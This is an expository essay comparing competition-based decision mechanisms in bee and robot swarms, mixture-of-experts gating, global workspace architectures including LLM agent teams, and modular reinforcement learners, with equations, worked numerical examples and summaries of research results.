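Models of swarms and brains share a basic form, in which two populations each build up support for one of two options, lose it over time, suppress each other and trigger a decision when one reaches a threshold. In *On Optimal Decision-Making in Brains and Social Insect Colonies*, Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009) used this similarity to apply the mathematics of primate decision-making to insect colonies. They showed that a colony could in theory make the statistically optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy, much as the drift-diffusion model does.

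That optimality result depended on scouts directly converting one another from one site to the other, which Seeley and colleagues did not find. They, including two of the 2009 authors, showed that with even a tiny amount of decay, the 2009 model deadlocks when the sites are equally good, because more scouts switch away from whichever site gains a majority and the swarm returns to an even split. Stop signals sent to all scouts alike also lead to deadlock. Only signals aimed at scouts for the other site break it, and only above a critical rate. The swarm then picks one of the equal sites at random.

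Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, write the stop-signal model in this form:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *γ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ − *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *β*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of scouts committed to site *i*, and *x*ᵤ is the share committed to none. From left to right, the terms stand for scouts who discover the site by themselves, scouts who abandon it, scouts recruited by dances, and scouts stopped by supporters of any other site *j*.

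| | Two-unit circuit | Bee model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of support over time | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of a rival | Subtracts *w* times its activity | Multiplies the sizes of the two groups |
| Active units recruit more activity | No | Yes, through dances |
| Shared pool of support | No | Yes, the uncommitted scouts |
| Size of the inputs affects whether there is a winner | No | Yes |

The swarm equation multiplies the sizes of the two groups of scouts because a stop signal requires two bees to meet. In the circuit, a strong unit subtracts the same amount from its rival's activity whether the rival is nearly silent or very active. In a swarm, a group with a tenth as many scouts meets opponents a tenth as often and loses a tenth as many members, so the equation needs no floor at zero to keep the group's size from becoming negative.

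The last row of the table matters most in practice. Doubling both inputs to the two-unit circuit doubles the activities and changes nothing else, so the circuit treats two bad options just as it treats two good ones. In the bee model, better sites produce more discoveries, dances and stop signals, and fewer scouts abandon them. Reina and colleagues use *r* for the strength of signalling relative to individual behaviour. In their model, a swarm choosing between two sites of the same quality *v* stays deadlocked until *r* exceeds (1 + 2*v*)/*v*². This threshold is 1.25 for *v* = 2 and about 0.78 for *v* = 3. A swarm with *r* = 1 would therefore stay undecided between two sites of quality 2 but choose at random between two sites of quality 3.

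Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, point out that deadlock between two poor sites could be useful, because an undecided swarm keeps some scouts free to find a third. In their simulations, the deadlock lasted until a better site appeared, and the swarm then chose it. A swarm that was running out of food could increase its stop signalling over time to force a choice between poor sites.

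Too much inhibition is harmful in this model, as it is in the circuit. Pais and colleagues found that a stable state for the worse site can suddenly appear as inhibition increases, so the swarm may end up there by chance. The model also shows hysteresis, which they propose using to identify this kind of mechanism in other systems. They found that its decisions were not statistically optimal in the cases they examined, although Reina and colleagues later described the model as quasi-optimal. These results come from equations, and biologists have yet to test most of them on swarms.

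Neurons are also simple compared with individually sophisticated insects, according to a University of Bristol statement about the 2009 paper. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a summary of Marshall's research project, adds that colonies have to go out and sample their options, while some neural models assume that evidence about every option arrives at a steady rate. The summary also says this contrast should not be overstated, because a brain that decides where to look is gathering evidence while it chooses. The comparison between bees and neurons holds much better for how each system chooses between known options than for how it learns about them.

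### Robot swarms with cross-inhibition

The bee model gives engineers a rule simple enough for very limited machines. Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, worked out how individual agents should behave so that the group matches the model's predictions. Under the basic rule, cross-inhibition, a robot with an opinion becomes undecided when it hears a conflicting one, and only undecided robots adopt the opinions of others. Under the main alternative, direct switching, a robot copies the opinion it hears.

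A short calculation shows why the undecided state helps. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of robots that favour two equally good options, *u* the undecided share and *q* the quality of both options. When supporters of A and B meet, each side loses members at the same rate. The undecided robots then hear the larger side more often, so its lead changes at the rate

d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = *q u* (*a* − *b*).

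Any lead therefore grows, as it does in the two-unit circuit when *w* is above 1. Under direct switching, conversions in the two directions cancel out, so only chance can break the tie.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules in simulations and in 24 experiments with 50 small robots. The robots moved over a floor of red and blue tiles and had to agree on one colour. Some of the information they received did not reflect their peers' opinions. It could come from robots that never change their opinion, from tampered messages, or from a robot's own brief observation of the floor. These three sources have the same effect in the equations, and the robot experiments used the robots' own observations.

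With even a little of this outside information, swarms using direct switching often reached only a slim majority or none. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority when up to about 17 per cent of updates came from outside, or up to about 40 per cent in a version where such information only made robots undecided. It was also faster, and its speed hardly changed with swarm size. However, it sometimes led the swarm to choose the worse option. A moderate amount of outside information could reduce these errors, because it removed the stable state in which the whole swarm favoured the worse option.

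Zakir and colleagues suggest cross-inhibition for swarms that must act without human help. For swarms that report to human operators, they see a case for direct switching, because prolonged indecision can show the operators that a choice is close, while a mechanism that reliably produces consensus hides this. They also caution that comparisons between robots and natural systems should be mainly qualitative.

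A swarm that has agreed on one option sometimes needs to switch to a better one, but the established choice can be hard to replace. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) started simulated swarms in full agreement on a site of quality 0.7, then introduced one of quality 0.8. When every robot could communicate with every other, swarms of more than 10 robots never switched. Swarms with a shorter communication range adapted better, although a very short range slowed them down. Full connectivity probably prevents switching because a robot that finds the new site receives almost only messages favouring the old one and soon abandons its own preference, whereas in a small neighbourhood a few such robots can reinforce one another.

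These simulations used cross-inhibition, but the accompanying mathematical model predicts the same effect for direct switching, so strong inhibition is not the whole explanation. The result still shows that designers can make a swarm more adaptable by changing who hears whom, without changing the inhibition rule. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (2019) modelled bees choosing between two feeders of changing quality and found that the details of inhibition also matter, because the colony's ability to adapt depended strongly on which bees stopped which others.

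### Experts and the gate that chooses them

A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each piece of input to a few of them. Researchers proposed the design in 1991, and many language models now use it. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the gate scores every expert and selects those with the highest scores. Because most experts stay idle, developers can give a model far more adjustable weights without increasing the computation per token.

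Early in training, an expert that happens to do well can receive more tokens, learn from them and do better still. The others receive few tokens and may stay untrained, a failure that *Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) calls expert collapse. The gate may get no signal about the experts it does not select. In the design described in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), it learns only through the experts it selects, unless the designers add a balancing term.

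Losing is harder to reverse for an expert than for a unit in the two-unit circuit. A silent unit still receives its input and takes over as soon as that input is strong enough, but an expert that isn't chosen gets no training, so it keeps falling further behind the others.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, sent each token to a single expert and used a balancing term that earlier researchers had developed. They added it to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

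*α* × *N* × Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

*N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the gate assigns to that expert, and *α* sets the strength of the term. Suppose four experts receive shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the gate's average probabilities are the same. Before multiplying by *α*, the term is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If the shares and probabilities are all 0.25, it is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1.

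Training can adjust *P*ᵢ but not *f*ᵢ directly, because *f*ᵢ is a count. The pressure to lower each expert's probability is proportional to its share of tokens, so it is seven times as strong for the busy expert as for each of the others. Fedus and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task.

Equal use does not guarantee a division of labour. In tests of the Switch design, *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) measured an imbalance of about 10 per cent without the balancing term and less than 0.4 per cent with it. The study concluded that in both cases the gate was in effect sending inputs to experts at random. Like the separate parts of Béna and Goodman's small networks, the experts did not take on separate jobs, even though their workloads were equal. The imbalance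 was modest even without the balancing term, so leaving the term out risks collapse but does not always cause it.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a balancing loss can harm the main task, because pressure towards equal use can conflict with specialisation. Many newer models therefore keep most of the balancing out of the loss. They give each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the gate selects experts. After every training step, a rule lowers the bias of each overused expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underused one. With the shares in the example and a step of 0.001, the first expert's bias would fall by 0.001 and the other three would rise by 0.001. The bias affects which experts the gate selects but not how much weight their answers receive.

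DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, made this method prominent. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), it performed better than models balanced purely by an added loss. Developers have since had to fix the method for larger models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early training runs in which the gate became unstable. With steps of a fixed size, the bias keeps overshooting its correct value, so the developers made each step's size depend on the imbalance, up to a limit. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the steps instead stay at full size for an initial period and then shrink gradually to zero.

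*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still calls the older method, the balancing loss, the dominant approach. Trinity Large and Beam use both methods, combining the bias rule with a small loss that encourages balance within each sequence of text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) does the same in its experiments, without a loss across whole batches.

### Whether experts are competitors

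Experts compete in the neuroscientist's sense because the gate sends each token to only a few experts, so choosing one leaves fewer places for the others. This scarcity and the feedback from training explain why a small early lead can grow into collapse, and why the remedies work by putting the leading expert at a disadvantage.

The economist's sense of "competition" adds nothing to the explanation here. A single training objective, which depends on the output of the whole network, sets the weights of the gate and all the experts. An idle expert is no worse off than a busy one and cannot adopt a better strategy to win back tokens, so rivalry does not make the experts try harder. Replacing "competition" with "feedback in the allocation of training data" would be clumsier but would lose none of the explanation.

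Experts also don't inhibit one another as the two units do. They exchange no signals, and the gate compares their scores. After training, the same input to the gate leads to the same experts, whatever the gate selected a moment before, so it would fail the test for winner-take-all that researchers applied to the fly. Past selections matter only during training, when an early lead can decide which experts learn anything.

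The comparison with bees is weakest in the outcome each system needs. A swarm needs one site to win, and stop signals help by strengthening the leading group's advantage. A mixture-of-experts network needs many experts to remain useful, so its designers add a term or a bias to stop any of them from pulling too far ahead. Strengthening the leader's advantage instead would probably leave the network with a few overloaded experts and many untrained ones.

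## Specialists that compete to broadcast in a shared workspace

In a global workspace, specialised modules compete to send a message, and the winner's message goes to all of them. The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer also compete, but for tokens, and they don't send each other messages.

The idea began in AI, moved to psychology and has since returned to AI. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021), groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, developed the first such architectures. Many specialised programs worked together on a problem through a short-lived shared memory. In the 1980s Bernard Baars turned the idea into global workspace theory to explain how the human brain, with many unconscious processes running at once, produces a single, very limited stream of consciousness.

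### The cycle, with three specialists

The theory describes a repeating cycle. Specialists work in parallel, for instance on recognising faces or planning movements. Those that support the same content form a coalition, and coalitions compete for a channel that can carry content from only one at a time. The winning content goes to every specialist, whose responses change what competes in the next round.

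Stanislas Dehaene is a neuroscientist who helped develop the theory's main brain-based version. In his lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (2026), he asks why a driver becomes aware of the low-fuel light while the car does not. Suppose an engineer gives the car a workspace and three specialists: Fuel, Route and Diary. Each attaches an urgency score to its message, and the message with the highest score wins.

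| Round | Fuel | Route | Diary | Broadcast to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel for 40 km (0.9) | Left turn in 2 km (0.4) | Meeting at 10:00 (0.2) | Fuel for 40 km |
| 2 | Fuel for 40 km (0.3) | Last filling station in range is a 10-minute detour (0.8) | Meeting at 10:00 (0.2) | 10-minute detour |
| 3 | Fuel for 39 km (0.3) | Left turn in 1 km (0.5) | Arrival at 10:05, so warn the client (0.7) | Warn the client |

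Fuel has no map, Route has no fuel gauge, and Diary has neither. The car can still work out that it should warn the client, because each specialist combines the latest broadcast with its own information. Fuel's score has to drop after its message goes out, or the same message would win every round.

The specialists produce the solution by cooperating, since none of them could have reached it alone. Fuel can broadcast its message without a list of who might use it. Baars and colleagues compare a broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond. Competition keeps the channel clear and makes all the specialists respond to the same message at the same time. This is neural competition, because Route loses nothing when Fuel's message goes first.

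Designers have tried several rules for choosing the winner. *Cognibit* (2026) describes a design for a networking app in which modules such as Emotion and Memory compete every tenth of a second. If none scores above 0.7, the system tries to form a coalition from the top three. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the Conscious Turing Machine, a model in which messages compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and those with higher scores are more likely to advance.

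In the brain version, the global neuronal workspace, the channel consists of neurons with long fibres that link distant areas of the cortex. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a small network of this kind in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Every stimulus caused a brief pulse in the areas nearest the input, but activity spread to the higher areas only when the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold. The higher areas then sent signals back, which kept the activity going. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden change ignition. It involves both cooperation and competition, because neurons that represent the same object excite one another while those that represent rival objects are silenced, much as in a winner-take-all circuit.

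### A workspace inside a neural network

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built the cycle of competition and broadcast into networks that learn. The modules in such networks usually exchange information in pairs, so 100 modules need 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons at each step. With a shared workspace of five memory slots, they need 100 × 5 comparisons to write to it and another 100 × 5 to read from it, or 1,000 in all.

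In the write step, each slot *j* gives every module *k* a score that measures how well the module's state matches what the slot already holds. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*a*ⱼₖ = exp(scoreⱼₖ) / Σᵢ exp(scoreⱼᵢ)

The slot then receives a mixture of the modules' messages, weighted by these shares. If three modules score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the first score rises to 3, the shares become 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the other two modules lose more than half their influence even though their scores have not changed. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of top-scoring modules may write.

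In the read step, each module scores the slots in the same way and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to its own state:

*h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *s*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *h*ₖ is the state of module *k*, *s*ₖⱼ is the share it gives to slot *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the message from that slot. Training adjusts how the modules write and read.

The benefits varied. On a test of tracking a hidden object through a video, the workspace raised accuracy only from 70.8 to 71.3 per cent, about as much as the results varied between runs. The gain was much larger when the task was to predict the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the network kept the balls apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

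| Pairs, no workspace | 2 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots | 8 slots | 10 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the drop in performance with ten slots as support for a limited channel. But a workspace with only two slots did worse than no workspace, even though the channel in the brain theory holds only one piece of content at a time. A designer therefore has to find the right capacity for each task, and the theory is little help in choosing it.

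### Language-model agents around a common workspace

*Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (Hao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to teams of language-model agents. Its system, BIGMAS, assembles a new team for every problem. One agent reads the problem, chooses up to ten roles, draws a graph of which agent may follow which, and sets up the workspace. The agents then run one at a time, and each receives the whole workspace and writes one entry. If several agents could go next, an orchestrator that sees the workspace and the full history picks one. The process ends when the last agent in the graph writes an answer or the system reaches its step limit.

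Hao and colleagues used 100 problems from each of three puzzles. In Game 24, the player must make 24 using four given numbers once each, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. In Six Fives, the player must make a target number using exactly six fives, so 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 − 5 − 5 would be an answer for 10. In the Tower of London, the player moves three coloured beads between three pegs to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. The typical Game 24 team had three agents, one to propose a calculation, one to check it and one to format the answer.

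The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single call to the model and by BIGMAS, for four of the six models. "Thinking" means the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| | Game 24 | Six Fives | Tower of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 12 → 30 | 6 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 → 100 | 96 → 100 | 79 → 87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48 → 68 | 15 → 38 | 40 → 46 |
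| GPT-5 | 96 → 100 | 95 → 100 | 91 → 98 |

The other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 with thinking. BIGMAS's largest gain was on the Tower of London, where it raised Claude 4.5 with thinking from 57 to 93 per cent.

A single call is a weak baseline for a team that makes many calls, so Hao and colleagues also compared BIGMAS with two established methods, using DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting for up to ten turns, solved 26, 18 and 10 per cent of the problems in the three puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, solved 30, 25 and 18 per cent. BIGMAS solved six, five and two more problems out of 100 than Tree of Thoughts, differences that could easily be due to chance.

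Hao and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the adaptable team and the shared workspace, not just from more searching. Their experiments cannot establish this because they did not run the same agents without the workspace or give the competing methods the same amount of computation. They acknowledge that BIGMAS uses more tokens in total than a single model. Their results also show that extra computation can greatly improve scores without a team. Thinking raised DeepSeek's score on Game 24 from 25 to 92 per cent, while BIGMAS raised it only to 36 per cent.

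BIGMAS also leaves out much of the theory. Its agents do not work in parallel or compete for access, and its workspace lacks the theory's tight limit on capacity. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a blackboard, which agents have to consult, from a broadcast, which reaches all of them at once. BIGMAS is closer to a blackboard, because an agent sees new entries only when its turn comes. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) finds a related gap in other systems. Some learn which agents to include in a team but not which content to admit to a broadcast, which the older workspace architecture LIDA was designed to learn.

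### Taking the workspace away

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) reports the kind of test that is missing for BIGMAS, but on a much smaller system. The language model it tests has 6.9 million adjustable weights and four modules. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The model needs both facts to answer "Where is the football?" It answered 98 per cent of such questions correctly with the workspace on, and its accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points with the workspace off. Accuracy on questions that needed only one fact fell by at most 2.3 points.

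This shows that the modules depended on the channel, but the second module might only have been passing on the first module's answer. He and Wu therefore swapped messages between inputs. Suppose that in one story Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital, and that in another Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the first story but insert the first module's message from the second. If the second module ignores the message, the answer is "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it combines the message "Bill" with its own record of where people are, the answer is "hospital", which is wrong in both stories. The models gave this third kind of answer in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap.

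In another version, three modules with different knowledge received the same message. After a swap, all three combined the new message with their own knowledge in 84 per cent of cases. This is the cooperation that global workspace theory describes. It did not depend on competition, since the modules still used the broadcast when He and Wu gave each one a fixed, equal share of the workspace. But two of the four modules had no facts to contribute, so competition had little irrelevant information to filter out. A system with hundreds of specialists might need competition more.

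### The test in human brains

The evidence for the brain version of the theory comes largely from experiments in which people sometimes notice a faint or brief stimulus and sometimes miss it. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews many studies in which brain activity in the two cases suddenly diverges about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the stimulus. When people notice the stimulus, strong activity spreads, particularly to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the parietal cortex, near the top of the head.

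The Cogitate Consortium published a stricter test in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of the neuronal workspace and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, sensors for the brain's magnetic fields and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

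| Prediction of the neuronal workspace | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity carries what a person sees | It distinguished faces from objects, with about 70 per cent accuracy from the electrodes (chance is 50) | It did not show which individual face or object a person saw, and gave at best weak signs of which way a face was turned |
| Prefrontal cortex ignites when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Many electrodes responded when it appeared | None of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses |
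| Prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with the visual areas that recognise the picture | A measure added later found this at about the right time | The measure agreed in advance did not |

The missing second ignition is the most serious problem for the theory. A person's experience changes when a picture disappears, so the workspace should update then. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing ignition, because other brain areas did respond when the picture disappeared, and prefrontal areas responded strongly when it appeared. A central prediction of the rival theory also failed, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture.

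Everyone could see the pictures clearly, so the study did not repeat the older comparison between noticed and missed stimuli. It also tested the proposed biology, not the computational idea behind it, and Ferrante and colleagues point out that supporters could revise the biology and keep the computational idea. In 2021, Baars and colleagues had already denied that global workspace theory gives any one region a dominant role. But in his 2026 lecture, Dehaene still lists as one of the theory's main predictions a complete prefrontal code for whatever a person is conscious of. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests planned in other primates and mice.

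### Whether a disputed theory can guide engineers

A disputed account of the brain can still be a good engineering plan. The failed predictions concern where and when activity occurs in a human brain, and a program can broadcast messages usefully without matching that activity. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system whose monitors compete to broadcast alerts about faulty software tools, and presents this arrangement "as an engineering pattern rather than a cognitive model". Dehaene thinks machines could be conscious if they processed information in the right way, but a designer can use a workspace without deciding whether he is right.

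If a design does not depend on the brain theory being true, the theory is also no evidence that the design works. "Brain-inspired" describes where the idea for BIGMAS came from, but it is no reason to expect BIGMAS to outperform a simpler system with the same computation.

Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the human prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some content, such as categories, and not finer details. An artificial workspace could likewise broadcast that there is a face ahead and leave the details with the specialist that recognised it. Nobody has shown that the brain works this way, so engineers would have to test whether the design helps in artificial systems.

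### The costs and benefits of a single channel

When specialists share a single channel, messages have to wait their turn. People attending to one briefly flashed stimulus may fail to see a second one that follows soon after, an effect called the attentional blink. Dehaene explains it as competition for a central system with limited capacity. In the car, a warning about a child in the road must not wait for Diary's message to finish. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving such alerts high priority in the workspace, though a separate alarm like Bryson and Stein's would still work if the workspace were blocked.

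Coordination also takes computation. In BIGMAS, designing the team and choosing which agent should go next used 45 to 54 per cent of the tokens, depending on the puzzle.

Errors spread through the workspace as easily as facts. Suppose the car's fuel gauge sticks and Fuel reports a range of 40 km when the tank is full. Route plans a needless detour and Diary warns the client, although both have worked correctly. Their agreement is no evidence that the tank is low, because both relied on the same message. In He and Wu's experiment with three receivers, one swapped message was usually enough to change all three answers. BIGMAS automatically checks that each entry goes to an existing place in the workspace, has the right format for it and is not empty. A wrong sum in the right format passes these checks, so another language model has to notice the mistake.

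Despite these drawbacks, a single channel gives people and programs one place to look for errors. Baars and colleagues describe unconscious "critics" that watch the workspace and interrupt when they detect a serious problem, such as a snake in what looks like the shadow of a branch. In the car, a critic with a record of the last refuelling could challenge Fuel's message before Route acts on it. The BIGMAS workspace is easy to read because its entries are largely in words. The number of decisions about which agent should go next can also be a warning sign. On Six Fives, it averaged 4.5 in failed runs and 1.9 in successful ones. Hao and colleagues suggest using this count to stop runs that are not making progress.

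But inspecting the workspace reveals only what passes through it. He and Wu trained another pair of models in which one module could read all the facts. When they blocked the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, and when they replaced it with a broadcast from a different input, no answers changed. Anyone monitoring that workspace would have been reading messages that had almost no effect on the answers.

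The brain theory predicts a similar gap. Mashour and colleagues describe an early simulation in which workspace activity rose while the network learned a new task, during effortful processing and after errors. According to the theory, as a task becomes routine, specialists can carry it out without the workspace. A machine that copied this feature would be hardest to inspect on the tasks it did most often. In their main models, He and Wu prevented the bypass by dividing the facts between modules, so that no module could answer the harder questions alone. This makes the workspace more informative to inspect, but every such answer has to go through the bottleneck.

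## Subagents with separate needs sharing one body

The specialists in a shared workspace send messages but have no goals of their own. Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal suggests a different design, in which each need has its own subagent and all the subagents depend on one body. Their goals can conflict because the body can't walk to the food and the water at the same time, so the subagents compete, in the economist's sense, over its next step.

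### Reward and action value

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numbers, called rewards, that measure how well it is doing. From these it learns action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and chooses well afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives two steps later adds 0.5² × 8 = 2.

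Q-learning, a common method, adjusts *Q*(*s*, *a*) after every step towards the reward received plus *γ* times the value of the best action in the new situation. The program can learn about an action this way regardless of why it took it, which matters when several learners share a body.

A standard agent merges all its needs into one reward and learns one set of action values. A modular agent has a separate learner for each need, trained only on the reward for that need. An arbitration rule then uses the learners' action values to choose one action.

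### Four learners against one

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a small grid world. Each of four resources was most plentiful in a different corner. The agent started in the centre, saw the resources in the 3 × 3 patch around it, and could move in four directions. It had to keep four internal levels, one for each resource, near a set-point of 5. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and rose by the amount of its resource at the agent's new position. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

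The reward was the reduction in a quantity called drive. For the single learner, drive combined the deviations of all four levels *h*ᵢ from the set-point:

*D* = √( Σᵢ |5 − *h*ᵢ|⁴ )

In the modular agent, each learner's drive depended on one level only, so the formula reduces to the square of that level's deviation. If food rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the food learner's reward is 4.5² − 4.4² = 0.89. If food rises from 4.5 to 4.6, the reward is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, so the same amount of food earns a starving agent about ten times as much reward as a nearly full one.

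The arbitration rule first added up the four learners' values for each action:

*Q*(*a*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*a*)

The agent then took the action with the highest total, except that with a small probability *ε* it moved at random. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because it suited the single learner best.

In the unchanging world, the agents differed mainly in how much random movement they needed. The researchers lowered *ε* from 1 to 0.01 over periods ranging from one step to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any of them. With almost no random movement, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners.

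Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before, to test how the agents coped with change. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's other levels drifted and did not clearly recover.

Some of this second advantage may come from the reward formula rather than from having separate learners. With one level fixed at 20, its deviation is 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If the agent corrects another level that is off by 1, the combined drive falls from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. Without the fixed level, the same correction would have earned 1. The single learner therefore lost nearly all its reward for meeting its remaining needs, while the separate learners' rewards did not change. A single learner rewarded on the plain sum of the four separate drives would be a fairer comparison.

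The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better with changing worlds, and they kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. Both versions simulated simple agents. The 2022 agents used deep Q-networks, a design that learned to play Atari games in 2013, so the results are evidence for a principle but provide little evidence about today's much larger systems.

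### Why disagreement produces exploration

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so random actions are usually added to make it explore. In the modular agent, one learner's exploitation provides some of this exploration for the others. When food is low, the food learner's values are large, so the body goes to the food corner whether or not that helps with water. If there is water on the way, the water learner learns about it. Once the agent has eaten, the food values shrink and another need takes the body somewhere else.

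Dulberg and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It fits their result but also depends on their world, where resources lie in different corners and every need recurs. If all the learners favoured the same route, no disagreement would lead them anywhere new. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, tested summed Q-learning in a grid of four rooms and report that it still needed a gradual reduction in randomness to perform at its best.

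Learners that share a goal can also learn from one another's experience. In *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Uchibe (2018) trained simple and complex networks side by side on control tasks. Simple networks learn quickly but may level off at lower performance. The complex networks learned faster with experience gathered by the simple ones than they did alone.

Researchers don't yet know whether brains work like the modular agent. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that the brain circuits that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, may carry separate values for food, water and threats. The simulations show that this arrangement would be useful to an animal, which makes it more plausible but doesn't establish that animals have it.

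### How the scale of the values decides the outcome

Suppose a food learner and a water learner have to agree on one of three actions. The first leads to food, the second to water, and the third to a place with a fair amount of both.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Water learner | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Highest single value | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 13 |

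If the agent chooses the action with the highest value from any single subagent, it takes action 1 and gets no water. If it adds up the subagents' values for each action, it takes action 3. Summing finds the compromise because it includes the values of second choices, which the first rule ignores.

If a designer tripled the water reward, all the water values would triple. The sums would become 10, 27 and 25, so the agent would take action 2. The other rule would also pick action 2, because the highest single value would be 27. The water learner would then determine the action under both rules, even though the animal would be no thirstier than before.

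Summing tolerates differences in scale better than the other rule does. If the water values are multiplied by *k*, summing picks the compromise for any *k* between 0.5 and about 2.33. Under the other rule, control passes from food to water as soon as *k* exceeds 1.11. But neither rule distinguishes a greater need from a larger unit of measurement, so whoever sets the scale of the rewards can decide which need controls the body. Dulberg and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all four needs the same formula, set-point and starting level. A designer who has to weigh a robot's battery against its passengers' comfort has no natural common scale for the two.

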